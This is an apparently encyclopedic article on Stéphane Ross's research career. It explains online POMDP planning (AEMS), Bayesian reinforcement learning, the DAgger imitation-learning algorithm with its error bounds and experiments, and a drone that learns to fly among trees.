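# The career of Stéphane Ross in planning, imitation learning and self-driving cars

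## Laval and McGill, 2005 to 2008: planning with incomplete information

Stéphane Ross is a machine learning researcher and engineer. He is best known as first author of the 2011 paper that introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a way to train a system to imitate an expert without letting its early mistakes lead to more. He took his first two degrees in Quebec, at Laval University and McGill University, where he worked on planning for machines that can observe only part of their surroundings. In 2013 he finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He then worked on self-driving cars, first at Google and later at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. The bibliographic site CSAuthors lists at least 26 papers under his name, dated 2006 to 2019.

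### Education

The fullest account of Ross's studies is his own first-person note on the *Stephane Ross* page of VideoLectures, a site that hosts recorded academic talks. The affiliations on his papers agree with it. In the summer of 2005, a student research award from NSERC, Canada's science funding council, paid for him to work at Laval's DAMAS laboratory with Sébastien Paquet, then a doctoral student. They worked on RoboCupRescue, a simulated disaster in which rescue agents must cooperate although each can see and communicate little. Ross stayed on part time during his last undergraduate year, studying game theory and how several agents can learn together under Brahim Chaib-draa. He completed his BSc in computer science at Laval at the end of the winter 2006 semester and spent that summer at the laboratory full time, working on the planning algorithms described below.

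He then moved to McGill's Reasoning and Learning Laboratory and completed an MSc under Joelle Pineau in the summer of 2008. He attended Laval only as an undergraduate. The Laval address on his later papers with Pineau belongs to Chaib-draa, who remained a co-author until 2011, and on one paper to Paquet as well, not to Ross. The record of his master's thesis is incomplete. Ross mentions it in the VideoLectures note and describes the research behind it, but gives no title, and the CSAuthors list includes his doctoral thesis but not this one.

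### States, policies and beliefs

Nearly all of this early work concerns sequential decisions. The *state* describes the world at one moment, in enough detail that nothing earlier affects what comes next. An agent, the robot or program that makes the decisions, picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent collects a *reward*, which may be negative. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. When a run has no fixed end, planners multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum of these discounted rewards is the *return*, and planning means looking for the policy with the highest expected return.

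Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations, and the probability of each one given the action just taken and the state it led to. The agent could choose its actions from the whole history of what it has done and observed, but that history grows without limit. A *belief state* does the same job in a fixed amount of space: it is the list of probabilities the agent gives to each possible state. After action a and observation z, the agent computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b:

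b′(s′) = Pr(z | s′, a) × Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is considered. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

RockSample, a test problem that Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004, is a convenient example. A robot on a grid must collect scientifically valuable rocks and leave the worthless ones. It always knows its own position, but it can learn about a rock only through a noisy sensor. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments on a version in which the sensor is right with probability (1 + 2^(−d/d₀))/2, where d is the distance to the rock and d₀ is a constant. The sensor's accuracy is 100 percent when the robot stands on the rock, 75 percent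 at distance d₀, and close to 50 percent from far away.

Suppose the robot is at distance d₀ and begins with a belief of 0.5 that the rock is good. Checking does not change the rock, so the sum in the formula drops out. One "good" reading raises the belief to (0.75 × 0.5) ÷ (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75. A second raises it to 0.5625 ÷ 0.625 = 0.9, while a "bad" reading at that point would have returned it to 0.5. If the reward is 10 for taking a good rock and −10 for taking a bad one, the two good readings raise the expected reward for taking the rock from 0 to 5 and then to 8. The checks themselves give no reward, so a planner can account for their value only by considering the beliefs they could lead to.

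Doing this exactly is very hard. POMDPs with a finite horizon are PSPACE-complete, so they are widely thought to have no efficient algorithm, and those with an infinite horizon are undecidable. Around 2006, researchers usually approximated a solution *offline*, computing an action for every possible belief before the task began. This could take hours and had to be redone after a small change in the task. *Online planning* chooses only the next action, by searching ahead from the current belief while the task runs, but the number of beliefs to search grows exponentially with depth. RockSample[7,8], with a 7 × 7 grid and eight rocks, has 13 actions and 2 observations, so each belief has up to 26 successors, and there can be almost 12 million beliefs at five steps.

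### Anytime Error Minimization Search

Laval already had an online planner, Real-Time Belief Space Search (RTBSS), which Paquet, Tobin and Chaib-draa published in 2005 and applied to RoboCupRescue. It searches to a fixed depth and discards an action once another is provably better, but it explores every observation equally, including those that will almost never occur. In *AEMS* (Anytime Error Minimization Search), Ross and Chaib-draa (2007) proposed growing the search tree one node at a time, wherever the remaining error matters most for the current decision. The search is "anytime", meaning that it can stop at any moment and still return an action.

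The current belief is the root of the tree. It branches into the possible actions, and each action branches into the observations that might follow. For each observation, the update formula gives a new belief. The leaves are the beliefs that the search has not yet looked beyond.

Every leaf has a lower and an upper bound, both computed by quick offline calculations. The lower bound L is an expected return that some simple policy is sure to achieve. The crudest choice is the Blind policy, which repeats a single action forever. The upper bound U is a return that no policy can exceed. One way to compute it, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty about the state will vanish after the next step. The search passes both bounds up the tree. An action's lower bound is its immediate expected reward plus γ times the probability-weighted average of the lower bounds beneath it, and a belief takes the highest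 lower bound among its actions. The search computes upper bounds in the same way. At the root, the error in the current estimate is at most the gap between U and L.

Which leaf should the search expand next? In a follow-up written at McGill, Ross, Pineau and Chaib-draa (2007), in *Theoretical Analysis of Heuristic Search Methods for Online POMDPs*, proved that the error at the root is never more than a sum over the leaves, in which a leaf at depth d contributes

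γᵈ × (probability of reaching the leaf) × (error at the leaf)

This probability assumes that the agent acts optimally along the way. Neither the optimal policy nor the true error is known before the planning problem is solved, so AEMS uses U − L in place of the error and an educated guess in place of the optimal policy.

For example, with γ = 0.95, a leaf two steps ahead with a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 8 contributes 0.9025 × 0.5 × 8, or about 3.6. A leaf four steps ahead with a probability of 0.1 and a gap of 20 contributes about 1.6. AEMS expands the nearer leaf, even though the farther leaf's value is much less certain, because doing so can remove more of the error in the present decision. The search then recomputes the bounds of the expanded node's ancestors and repeats. Each node keeps a pointer to the best leaf beneath it, so the search can find the next leaf without scanning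 the whole tree. When time runs out, or the gap at the root falls to a chosen tolerance ε, the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. The next search starts from the part of the tree that matches what the agent then observes.

The guess about the optimal policy comes in two versions. AEMS1 estimates the chance that each action is the best one by treating its value as equally likely to lie anywhere between its bounds. AEMS2 simply assumes that the action with the highest upper bound is the best. This optimism is reasonable because only leaves under such actions can lower the upper bound at the root. Hansen had used the same rule in 1998 in an algorithm for searching over policies.

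The 2007 theorem covers both. It shows that the search finds an action within ε of optimal after a finite number of expansions, provided the guess always keeps some minimum probability on the action with the highest upper bound while the gap is above ε. The proof relies on discounting, which makes deeper leaves contribute less, so the search cannot follow one branch forever while a shallow leaf with a substantial contribution remains unexpanded. Ross, Pineau and Chaib-draa called this, to their knowledge, the strongest theoretical result then available for online POMDP planning. But the theorem sets no limit on the number of expansions, and a robot with one second to choose an action needs such a limit.

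### One second per action

In their 2008 survey, Ross, Pineau, Paquet and Chaib-draa tested how much this matters. On RockSample[7,8], which has 12,545 states, they gave each method one second per action and ran it 20 times on each of the 256 combinations of good and bad rocks. All methods started from the same QMDP upper bound. Three of the methods compared with AEMS2 also choose leaves by a rule. Satia and Lave's 1973 method multiplies the discount, observation probability and gap, but doesn't estimate which actions are good. BI-POMDP follows the actions with the highest upper bound but doesn't account for how probable the observations are. HSVI-BFS, which they adapted from an offline planner, is a greedy approximation of AEMS2.

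| Method | Return, Blind lower bound | Reduction of the initial gap, Blind | Return, PBVI lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEMS2 | 20.75 | 52.4% | 21.37 |
| HSVI-BFS | 20.53 | 51.7% | 21.46 |
| BI-POMDP | 18.43 | 33.3% | 21.36 |
| AEMS1 | 10.30 | 9.5% | 17.10 |
| RTBSS | 10.30 | 9.7% | 19.45 |
| Satia and Lave | 7.35 | 3.6% | 19.09 |

AEMS2 achieved twice the return of RTBSS, Laval's earlier planner, when both used the Blind bound. Its lead over HSVI-BFS was within the margin of error. AEMS1 has the same guarantee as AEMS2 but did no better than RTBSS.

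The failure of Satia and Lave's rule helps to explain this. In RockSample a move has a certain outcome, while a first check of a rock has two outcomes with a probability of 0.5 each. Any rule that multiplies by the probability of the observation therefore favours long strings of moves. With Satia and Lave's rule the search never looked beneath a check, and the robot drove east out of the grid, as it did under the Blind policy. AEMS2 avoids this problem because it considers only the actions with the highest upper bounds. AEMS1 gives some weight to every action that the bounds have not yet ruled out, so it probably shares some of the bias towards moves. Ross and colleagues also blamed its estimate of each action's chance of being optimal, which fitted this problem poorly. In the words of the 2007 analysis, "not all admissible heuristics are equally useful". AEMS1 would still converge given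 enough time, but in one second its tree held 579 beliefs on average, against 3,145 for AEMS2.

The last column of the table uses a better lower bound from PBVI, an offline method that plans for a sample of beliefs. The PBVI bound took about 40 minutes to compute, compared with four seconds for the Blind bound, and improved AEMS2 by only 0.62. With one second to search, most of the benefit came from choosing well where to search. On a larger RockSample with 102,401 states, however, the quality of the offline bound made a large difference once the time per action fell below one second.

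AEMS2 had the best average return on all three test problems in the 2007 analysis. One was a variant of RockSample in which the robot gets a noisy view of all the rocks after every action. The survey added a smaller instance of that variant, on which BI-POMDP outscored AEMS2, 22.75 to 21.18. On the larger instance, AEMS1 came within 0.1 of AEMS2. *Analysis and a home assistance application of online AEMS2 planning* (2016) still places AEMS2 near the top of planner rankings almost a decade later, and describes it as usually near-optimal on problems small enough for it to handle. By then, newer planners such as POMCP and DESPOT could handle larger problems.

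### Learning the model while acting

AEMS requires a model that gives the probability of every transition and observation. For a real robot, these probabilities are usually estimates. In the main line of his master's research, which he began publishing in 2007, Ross dropped the assumption that they are known.

An agent that must learn its model has to choose between exploring to learn more and exploiting what it has already learned. Bayesian reinforcement learning resolves this tradeoff in principle by keeping a probability distribution over possible models and using it to plan. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extended this approach, which earlier work had applied to agents that can observe the state, to agents that can't observe it directly.

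They keep two sets of counts, one for how often each action has led from one state to another and one for how often each observation has followed. Dividing a count by its total gives the expected probability. An agent that cannot observe the state cannot determine which count to increase, so they include the counts in the hidden state. The belief then becomes a distribution over combinations of a physical state and values for all the counts.

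The Tiger problem, a standard toy example, shows how the agent updates its counts. A tiger waits behind the left or the right door, and the agent may listen or open a door. Suppose the agent starts with counts of five correct and three wrong sounds for each side, an expected accuracy of 62.5 percent. It listens and hears the tiger on the left. With probability 0.625, the tiger is on the left and the sound was correct, which raises the "correct" count for the left side to six. With probability 0.375, the tiger is on the right and the sound was wrong, which raises the "wrong" count for the right side to four. The agent keeps track of both possibilities, so later evidence about the tiger's location is also evidence about the accuracy of the agent's hearing.

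The enlarged problem is also a POMDP, and its model is fully known because the rule for raising counts is fixed, so ordinary planning applies. An action that improves the counts leads to beliefs from which the agent can earn more, and its expected return includes that gain. The agent can therefore use a single plan to balance learning the model against locating the hidden state and earning reward now, without a separate bonus for exploration.

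The enlarged problem has infinitely many states because the counts can grow forever. Ross and his co-authors proved that an agent loses little by capping the counts, because one more event hardly changes a probability already based on many. Even the capped problem is usually too big to solve offline. The agent also cannot track its belief exactly for long, because with |S| physical states, up to |S|^(t+1) combinations can have nonzero probability after t steps. For a problem with 36 states, that is up to about 1.7 million combinations after three steps.

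The experiments therefore kept only a handful of combinations and searched two or three steps ahead. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011), the full journal version, contains the most telling one. It used a 3 × 3 RockSample with two rocks, which has 36 states, and the robot was not given its sensor's accuracy. The robot began each simulation with four candidate sensors, whose accuracy at each distance was drawn at random between 45 and 95 percent, and tracked the 16 most probable combinations. After about 50 episodes it collected as much reward as a robot with the true model. In a second test, the robot started with a strong but mistaken belief that its sensor erred only once in 17 readings. It collected poor rewards at first and needed about 80 episodes to recover.

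These results are encouraging, but the problem was very small, and the robot was given a model of how its own moves worked and the fact that its sensor's accuracy depended only on distance. No single way of thinning the belief was best on every task. Keeping the most probable combinations worked best in RockSample, but in a simulated task of following a person, keeping the combinations that best preserved the expected return worked much better. Ross and colleagues warned that an agent may settle on a wrong model that predicts its observations perfectly well if transitions and observations are both unknown, the starting counts carry little information, and the agent cannot observe its rewards. They also noted that nobody had yet deployed Bayesian reinforcement learning in the real world.

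Ross pursued two extensions while the journal paper was in preparation. The first was to larger problems. Most earlier Bayesian methods, even for agents that can see the state, had handled no more than 10 to 20 states. In *Model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning in large structured domains*, Ross and Pineau (2008) described the state by many separate variables instead of one long list, and had the agent learn the probabilities and which variables influence which while it planned online. They reported good performance with thousands of states in simulated network administration. The second extension was from discrete grids to continuous quantities such as a robot's position. It produced a 2008 conference paper on robot navigation and another in 2009 that used Gaussian processes, a way of learning an unknown smooth function together with the uncertainty about it.

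Sammie Katt, Frans Oliehoek and Christopher Amato substantially addressed the Bayes-Adaptive POMDP's scaling problem in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017), which adapted POMCP to the model. Each run simulates forward from one combination of state and counts drawn from the belief, and the search averages over many runs. The planner never has to enumerate all the combinations that might follow, a requirement that had limited Ross's version to looking a few steps ahead.

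## Carnegie Mellon to 2011: compounding errors and DAgger

At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, Ross turned from planning to imitation learning and worked with J. Andrew (Drew) Bagnell. It is uncertain when they began working together. Ross's VideoLectures note stops at his master's degree in the summer of 2008, and their earliest joint paper appears to be *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), from the AISTATS machine learning conference in Sardinia in May 2010, so he must have arrived between those dates.

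Geoffrey Gordon, of the university's Machine Learning Department, joined Ross and Bagnell for the DAgger paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). The paper has no statement of who did what, so Gordon's contribution is unknown. Bagnell later chaired the committee for Ross's 2013 thesis, *Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*, and Gordon was a member.

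### Steering a car from images

The planning algorithms Ross worked on in Quebec needed a reward to maximise. In *imitation learning*, the learner instead trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations or corrections. This suits tasks that a person can do but can't easily reduce to rules.

Driving was an early use of imitation learning. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau drove Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle while a computer recorded coarse camera images and the steering angle for each. He then trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains imitation learning with a simpler driving example from Ross's experiments. A person drives around a track in a video game, linear regression is used to predict the steering angle from the screen image,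 and the resulting policy takes over.

This is *behaviour cloning*, ordinary supervised learning on the situations that the expert met. In the game, the car leaves the road several times a lap. The usual explanations for this failure don't fit. Later results showed that a linear policy is good enough for this track. The policy predicts the driver's steering almost as well on held-out images as on the training images, so it has not merely memorised them. More laps of demonstration do not help either.

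Supervised learning assumes that the examples in use come from the same distribution as the examples in training, but the policy's steering determines which images come next. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so nearly all the training images show the view from there. Eventually the policy steers a little wrong and the car drifts towards the edge, where the images are unlike those in training. This makes the policy more likely to steer wrong again, and the car drifts further. Pomerleau had already recognised the problem and used synthetic images and extra training on hard cases to counter it. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much worse it could make a policy perform.

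### The quadratic bound

Take a task with T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that

expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

As long as the learner has copied the expert perfectly, it is in a situation the expert could have reached, so the error rate ε applies. The chance that it departs from the expert at least once in T decisions is therefore at most Tε. After that, it may be in a situation the expert never reached, and we can't predict its behavior there from a low error rate on the expert's situations. In the worst case, every remaining decision costs 1, for a total of up to T. Multiplying the chance of a departure, Tε, by its greatest possible cost, T, gives T²ε.

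Suppose T is 1,000 and ε is 0.0001. At most one run in ten contains a departure, but such a run may add 1,000 to the cost, so the expected extra cost can be as high as 100. If errors did not compound, each would add 1, and the expected extra cost would be 0.1, a thousand times less.

The extra cost can reach 100 because ε is an average over the whole run, and all the errors may fall on the first decision. The learner then goes wrong at the first step in one run out of ten, which can spoil that entire run. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the extra cost is smaller, since a mistake halfway through can spoil only the remaining half. For that case, lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University add up the steps that remain after each possible first mistake and multiply by ε, giving ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about 50 here. That sum still grows with the square of T, so doubling the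 length of the task can roughly quadruple the extra cost.

Not every problem is this bad, but some are. Ross and Bagnell constructed one in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's, plus T²ε. If the expert's cost is zero, the learner's is the full 100. Matti Kääriäinen had found the same growth in 2006 for a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, the program always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last guess. His formula gives about 47 expected mistakes for the same T and ε.

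The total cost of a run cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the 2010 bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. Once ε reaches 1/T, the bound guarantees nothing beyond that maximum. Ross's racing experiments used five steering decisions a second, a rate at which 1,000 decisions take a little over three minutes. A policy that agreed with the driver on 99.9 percent of decisions would have no useful guarantee over a run of that length.

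### Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies. In both, the learner acts during training, and the expert provides the right action for each situation that results.

*Forward training* fits a separate policy for each of the T decisions. The first policy learns from what the expert does at the start of a run. To train the second, the learner makes the first decision, then the expert takes over, and the second policy learns from how the expert steers at that moment. For the hundredth, the learner makes the first 99 decisions before the expert takes over. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of situation it will meet in use. If the early policies tend to drift left, the later ones learn how the expert corrects for it.

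This is impractical because it needs so many policies. They have to be trained in order, and stopping early leaves the rest of the run without a policy. One lap in the racing game takes about 1,000 decisions, so it would need about as many rounds of training, and an ordinary car journey has no fixed number of decisions.

*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) needs no fixed horizon. It adapts an idea from SEARN, Daumé, Langford and Marcu's method for predicting sequences and other structured outputs. At first the expert makes every decision. In each round, the current mixture of expert and learned policies is in control, the expert labels the situations it reaches, and a new policy learns from those labels. The new policy then takes over a small fraction α of the expert's decisions, so after n rounds the expert still makes (1 − α)ⁿ of all decisions. At the end, SMILe removes the expert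 and scales up the shares of the learned policies. The finished controller picks one of these policies at random for each decision.

Some of the policies in the mixture are bad, and the random choice keeps selecting them. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the settings in the racing experiment below, the first policy makes about 11 percent of the final decisions and the last only 1.5 percent. The first policy is plain behaviour cloning, trained only on the expert's own driving, and it controls the kart roughly once every two seconds. The theoretical guarantee also requires a much slower handover. To guarantee a cost that grows almost in proportion to T, α must shrink like 1/T² and the number of rounds must grow like T² log T. For T = 1,000 that means millions of rounds, ignoring constants.

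### The DAgger loop

DAgger also collects the expert's labels on situations that the learner reaches, but it produces a single policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. It does this by keeping all the data from every round and retraining on the whole collection. In the racing game, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any initial policy. The choice usually makes no difference, because the expert normally drives the whole first round.
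3. Begin round i by setting the driver for that round. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and the current learned policy chooses it otherwise.
4. Let this driver complete one or more runs, and record every situation it meets.
5. Label each of those situations with the action the expert would take there. If the kart is sliding towards the right-hand edge, the label might be "hard left". When the learned policy is driving, the label goes into the data but does not move the kart, which may well fall off.
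6. Add the labelled situations to D, without discarding anything from earlier rounds.
7. Train the next policy on all of D by ordinary supervised learning, and return to step 3.
8. After N rounds, test the learned policies and keep the best one.

If the learner steers too close to the edge of the road in one round, the next policy trains on examples of what to do there. It also trains on the older data, so it can still drive in the middle of the road.

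The mixing in step 3 is optional. Ross and colleagues usually set β to 1 in the first round, so training begins with a normal demonstration. In the simplest version β is 0 afterwards, leaving nothing to tune. Alternatively, β can shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Early policies have seen little data and make many mistakes, so they can fill D with situations that a better policy would never reach. Letting the expert act some of the time makes these early runs more useful. But the expert's share, averaged over all rounds, must fall towards zero, or the data will not represent what the learner does by itself.

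### The reduction to online learning

The learner and the situations it is trained on both change in every round, so it isn't obvious that training will settle on a good policy. Ross and colleagues treated training as *online learning*, which already had a well-developed theory, and used that theory to show that it does.

In each round of online learning, the learner chooses a policy before seeing the loss function used to score it. The loss function can change from round to round, and can even be chosen to make the learner do badly. *Regret* is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. In *no-regret online learning*, regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sequence of loss functions.

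For imitation, Ross and colleagues defined the score in round i as a policy's disagreement with the expert in the situations that policy i reached. When policy i itself receives this score, the result is its error rate on the situations it creates, which is the quantity that behaviour cloning fails to control. With a no-regret method, the average of these error rates over N rounds is at most

ε_N + γ_N

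where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and γ_N is the regret. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average. If, say, the best policy in hindsight disagrees with the expert 1 percent of the time and the regret is down to 0.5 percent, then some policy disagrees at most 1.5 percent of the time on its own situations. The learner's influence on its data does no harm to the argument, because a no-regret method can cope with any sequence of scores.

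Retraining on all past data is a standard online method known as Follow-the-Leader. It has no regret when the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Regularised linear regression meets this condition. Other no-regret methods could replace Follow-the-Leader and keep the guarantee. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that this was a stronger requirement than in the 2010 reductions, which needed only a classifier. Neural networks generally do not meet the convexity condition, although *An Invitation to Imitation* reports that the approach often works well outside the proven cases.

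Turning an error rate into a cost takes one more quantity, u. It is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Imagine that the expert takes over from the learner after some number of steps, and compare the cost with that of a takeover one step later. The two differ only if the learner gets that extra step wrong, and then by at most u. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives at most uT times the learner's error rate. For the best policy that DAgger finds, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT,

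expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTε_N + a constant

With T = 1,000, an error rate of 0.0001 and u = 5, the middle term is 0.5, compared with 100 in the earlier bound. But ε in the 2010 bound is the learner's error on the expert's situations, while ε_N is the best available policy's error on all the situations the learners encountered. ε_N can be much larger, because there may be no policy of the chosen kind that can copy the expert in both ordinary and unusual situations.

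If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. It is also small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, as a driver can after drifting slightly out of lane. But when one wrong action does permanent damage, such as driving over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T² and is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* later proved that, in the worst case, a learner cannot improve on behaviour cloning even if it can query the expert.

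The proof also requires an impractical amount of training. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds has to grow with T², although Ross and colleagues thought a finer analysis might reduce this to roughly T. Their experiments used 20 rounds, so the good results below support the method in practice more than they confirm the theorem.

### Two games and a handwriting test

The first test used Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game that Ross and Bagnell had also used in 2010. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the centre. A human expert labelled each image with the correct joystick position. The policy was a linear function of the colours in an image shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels, and it steered the kart at a fixed speed. SMILe and DAgger each got one lap of new data per round, or about 1,000 labelled images.

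Behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. According to *An Invitation to Imitation*, it fell off the track about three or four times a lap. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it had a policy that never did. It also steered more smoothly. Since all three methods used the same kind of linear policy, the difference came from the training data and, in SMILe's case, from the random mixing. Training and testing used the same track, so the experiment doesn't show how well the policy would drive on another.

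In the harder Super Mario Bros. task, the learner controlled four buttons (left, right, jump and speed) on randomly generated stages, using 27,152 yes-or-no features that described the area around Mario and the recent past. The expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the results of its actions exactly. Each round provided 5,000 labelled situations. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario travelled before he died, finished the stage or reached the 60-second limit. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

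Under behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data had no examples of how to get free. The methods that collected data from the learner's own play learned how. DAgger travelled farther than SMILe, and farther than SEARN at all ten settings tried. Its best average distance was 3,030, about 70 percent of a stage, with the expert's share of control halving each round. With no expert control after the first round, it reached 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggested that the small difference came from early rounds in which Mario spent much of the time stuck in one place and produced repetitive data. Learning was slower when the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, and the policy was still improving when that experiment ended.

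The third task was reading handwritten words, one letter at a time from left to right. The program used the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous one, so an early mistake could cause another. The correct spelling served as the expert. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters, divided into ten parts. The researchers trained on nine parts and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

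| Training method | Characters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter predicted independently | 82% |
| Previous letter always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

SEARN did about as well as DAgger in this test, both at its best setting and when it replaced its whole policy in every round, an approach that had been unstable in Mario. Only the feature for the previous letter depends on the program's earlier choices, so mistakes can't compound nearly as much as they can in a game.

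The three tasks also differ in how much effort it takes to get the expert's labels. The handwriting dataset already contains the correct letters, regardless of what the program guesses. In Mario, a planner can label any situation automatically. The racing game is closer to most practical uses, since in every round a person has to judge the right steering for images that the learner's driving produces, while the kart ignores the corrections. Behaviour cloning needs only recordings of the expert at work, whereas DAgger needs the expert to stay available throughout training and to know what to do in situations that good driving would have avoided. With a physical machine, the learner's mistakes also happen in the real world, as they did when Ross later applied the method to a drone flying among trees.

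## Carnegie Mellon from 2011 to 2013: wider uses, a flying robot and the thesis

DAgger applies to any task, not only driving, in which a predictor's outputs affect what it has to predict next, as long as something can supply the right answers for the resulting situations. Between 2011 and 2013, Ross used the same idea to label scenes, model a helicopter and choose lists of items, and he tested the original version on a real drone.

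### Scenes, helicopters and lists

Ross published the work on scenes in 2011 with Bagnell, Daniel Munoz and Martial Hebert, a computer vision researcher at the Robotics Institute. The task is to label what each part of a scene shows. Each label is a clue to the labels around it, so the program guesses them all and then revises each guess using the neighbouring ones. A program that trains with correct neighbouring labels never learns to cope with the wrong ones it will produce in use. The 2011 method therefore runs the program on training scenes, records the flawed guesses it works from, pairs them with the correct labels and retrains it. The Robotics Institute notice of Ross's thesis proposal mentions preliminary results on 3D point clouds and on estimating the layout of surfaces from a single image. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell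 (2014) cited the 2011 paper as evidence that deterministic predictions work better in practice than random mixtures of the kind SEARN uses.

For the helicopter, the goal was to learn a model of how the machine responds to its controls, which engineers call *system identification*. They record some flights, fit a model and compute the controller that performs best in the model. But the model is reliable only near the recorded states. If it wrongly predicts that flight is easy somewhere else, the controller will tend to steer the helicopter there.

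In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) collected data in rounds. Half the samples in each round came from an exploration source, such as an expert's flights, and half from flying the current controller. After each round, they refitted the model to all the data and computed a new controller. The exploration samples keep the model accurate in states that a good controller would visit, even if the current one never reaches them. Fitting the model only once gives a performance bound that depends on how much more often the learned controller visits a state than the exploration data covers it. That ratio can be arbitrarily large, and it does not appear in the bound for the iterative method.

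They tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In the hovering task, they compared three sources of exploration data. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three, while fitting the model to exploration data alone worked with only one source in each version of the task. The iterative method also eventually outperformed the expert, a controller computed from a simplified model that was inaccurate in the states that noise and delay pushed the helicopter into. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which used the expert's flights only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled for lack of exploration. The results were similar for a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a point while facing it.

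Choosing a list is also sequential, because the value of an item depends on what is already in the list. A second news article about the same event adds little to the first. Rewards with diminishing returns like this are *submodular*, and greedy selection, which always adds the most useful remaining item, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the value of the best list of the same length. But greedy selection requires the reward, which is unknown for a new reader or document. Earlier methods learned a separate predictor for each position in the list, much as forward training learns a separate policy for each decision. In *Learning Policies for Contextual Submodular Prediction*, Ross, Zhou and colleagues (2013) trained a single predictor for all positions. The predictor builds a list, and at each position the training data record how much each possible item would have added to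 the list so far. Its early choices therefore affect the examples it learns from for later positions.

With unlimited training, and if the class of predictors contains one that does well on these examples, a list of m items achieves at least 1 − e^(−m/k) of the value of the best list of k items. That is 63 percent when m equals k and 86 percent when m is twice k. Ross and his co-authors applied the method to news recommendation, document summarisation and choosing candidate movements for a robot arm.

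### Flying through a forest

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) applied DAgger to a physical machine in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*. They used a Parrot AR.Drone, a cheap 420-gram quadrotor with one forward-facing camera. It flew at a fixed speed and height while a program on a separate computer steered it left or right around trees.

The program divided each image into a 15 × 7 grid of overlapping windows. For each window, it computed 58 numbers describing strong edges, the direction and strength of texture, and optical flow (the apparent motion between frames, which is greater for nearby objects). The team left out colour because it changes with the light and can make leaves hard to tell from grass. Nine more numbers covered recent commands, sideways drift and change of heading. The controller multiplied each of these roughly 6,100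 numbers by a weight learned by regularised linear regression, then added up the results to get a sideways velocity.

After an initial demonstration, the drone flew itself while a pilot used a joystick to show what it should have done. The joystick no longer moved the drone, so the pilot could not feel how strong a turn was and tended to steer too hard. The team added a line to the video that moved with the joystick to show roughly where the command would lead. The pilot also reacted too late when the drone swerved unexpectedly, so the team let him label the flight afterwards from video played at a third of normal speed. DAgger calls for labels even in situations that end in a crash, so the pilot could take over or force a landing. The data then covered only a "safe" region, and the guarantee holds only if some learnable policy can stay inside it.

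The first tests took place indoors among plastic trees, at 0.35 metres per second. All three training rounds used the same 11 arrangements of obstacles. The paper illustrates one arrangement in which the controllers from the first two rounds both failed to avoid an obstacle. After the third round, the drone completed all 11 without the pilot's help.

Outdoors, the team trained one controller in a park and another in dense forest, again over three rounds, with the drone on a light tether.

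| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | about 1 per 12 × 12 m | about 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | about 1 m/s | about 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Further flights with the final controller | 800 m | 400 m |
| Distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
| Same, ignoring failures due to narrow view or foliage | about 120 m | about 120 m |
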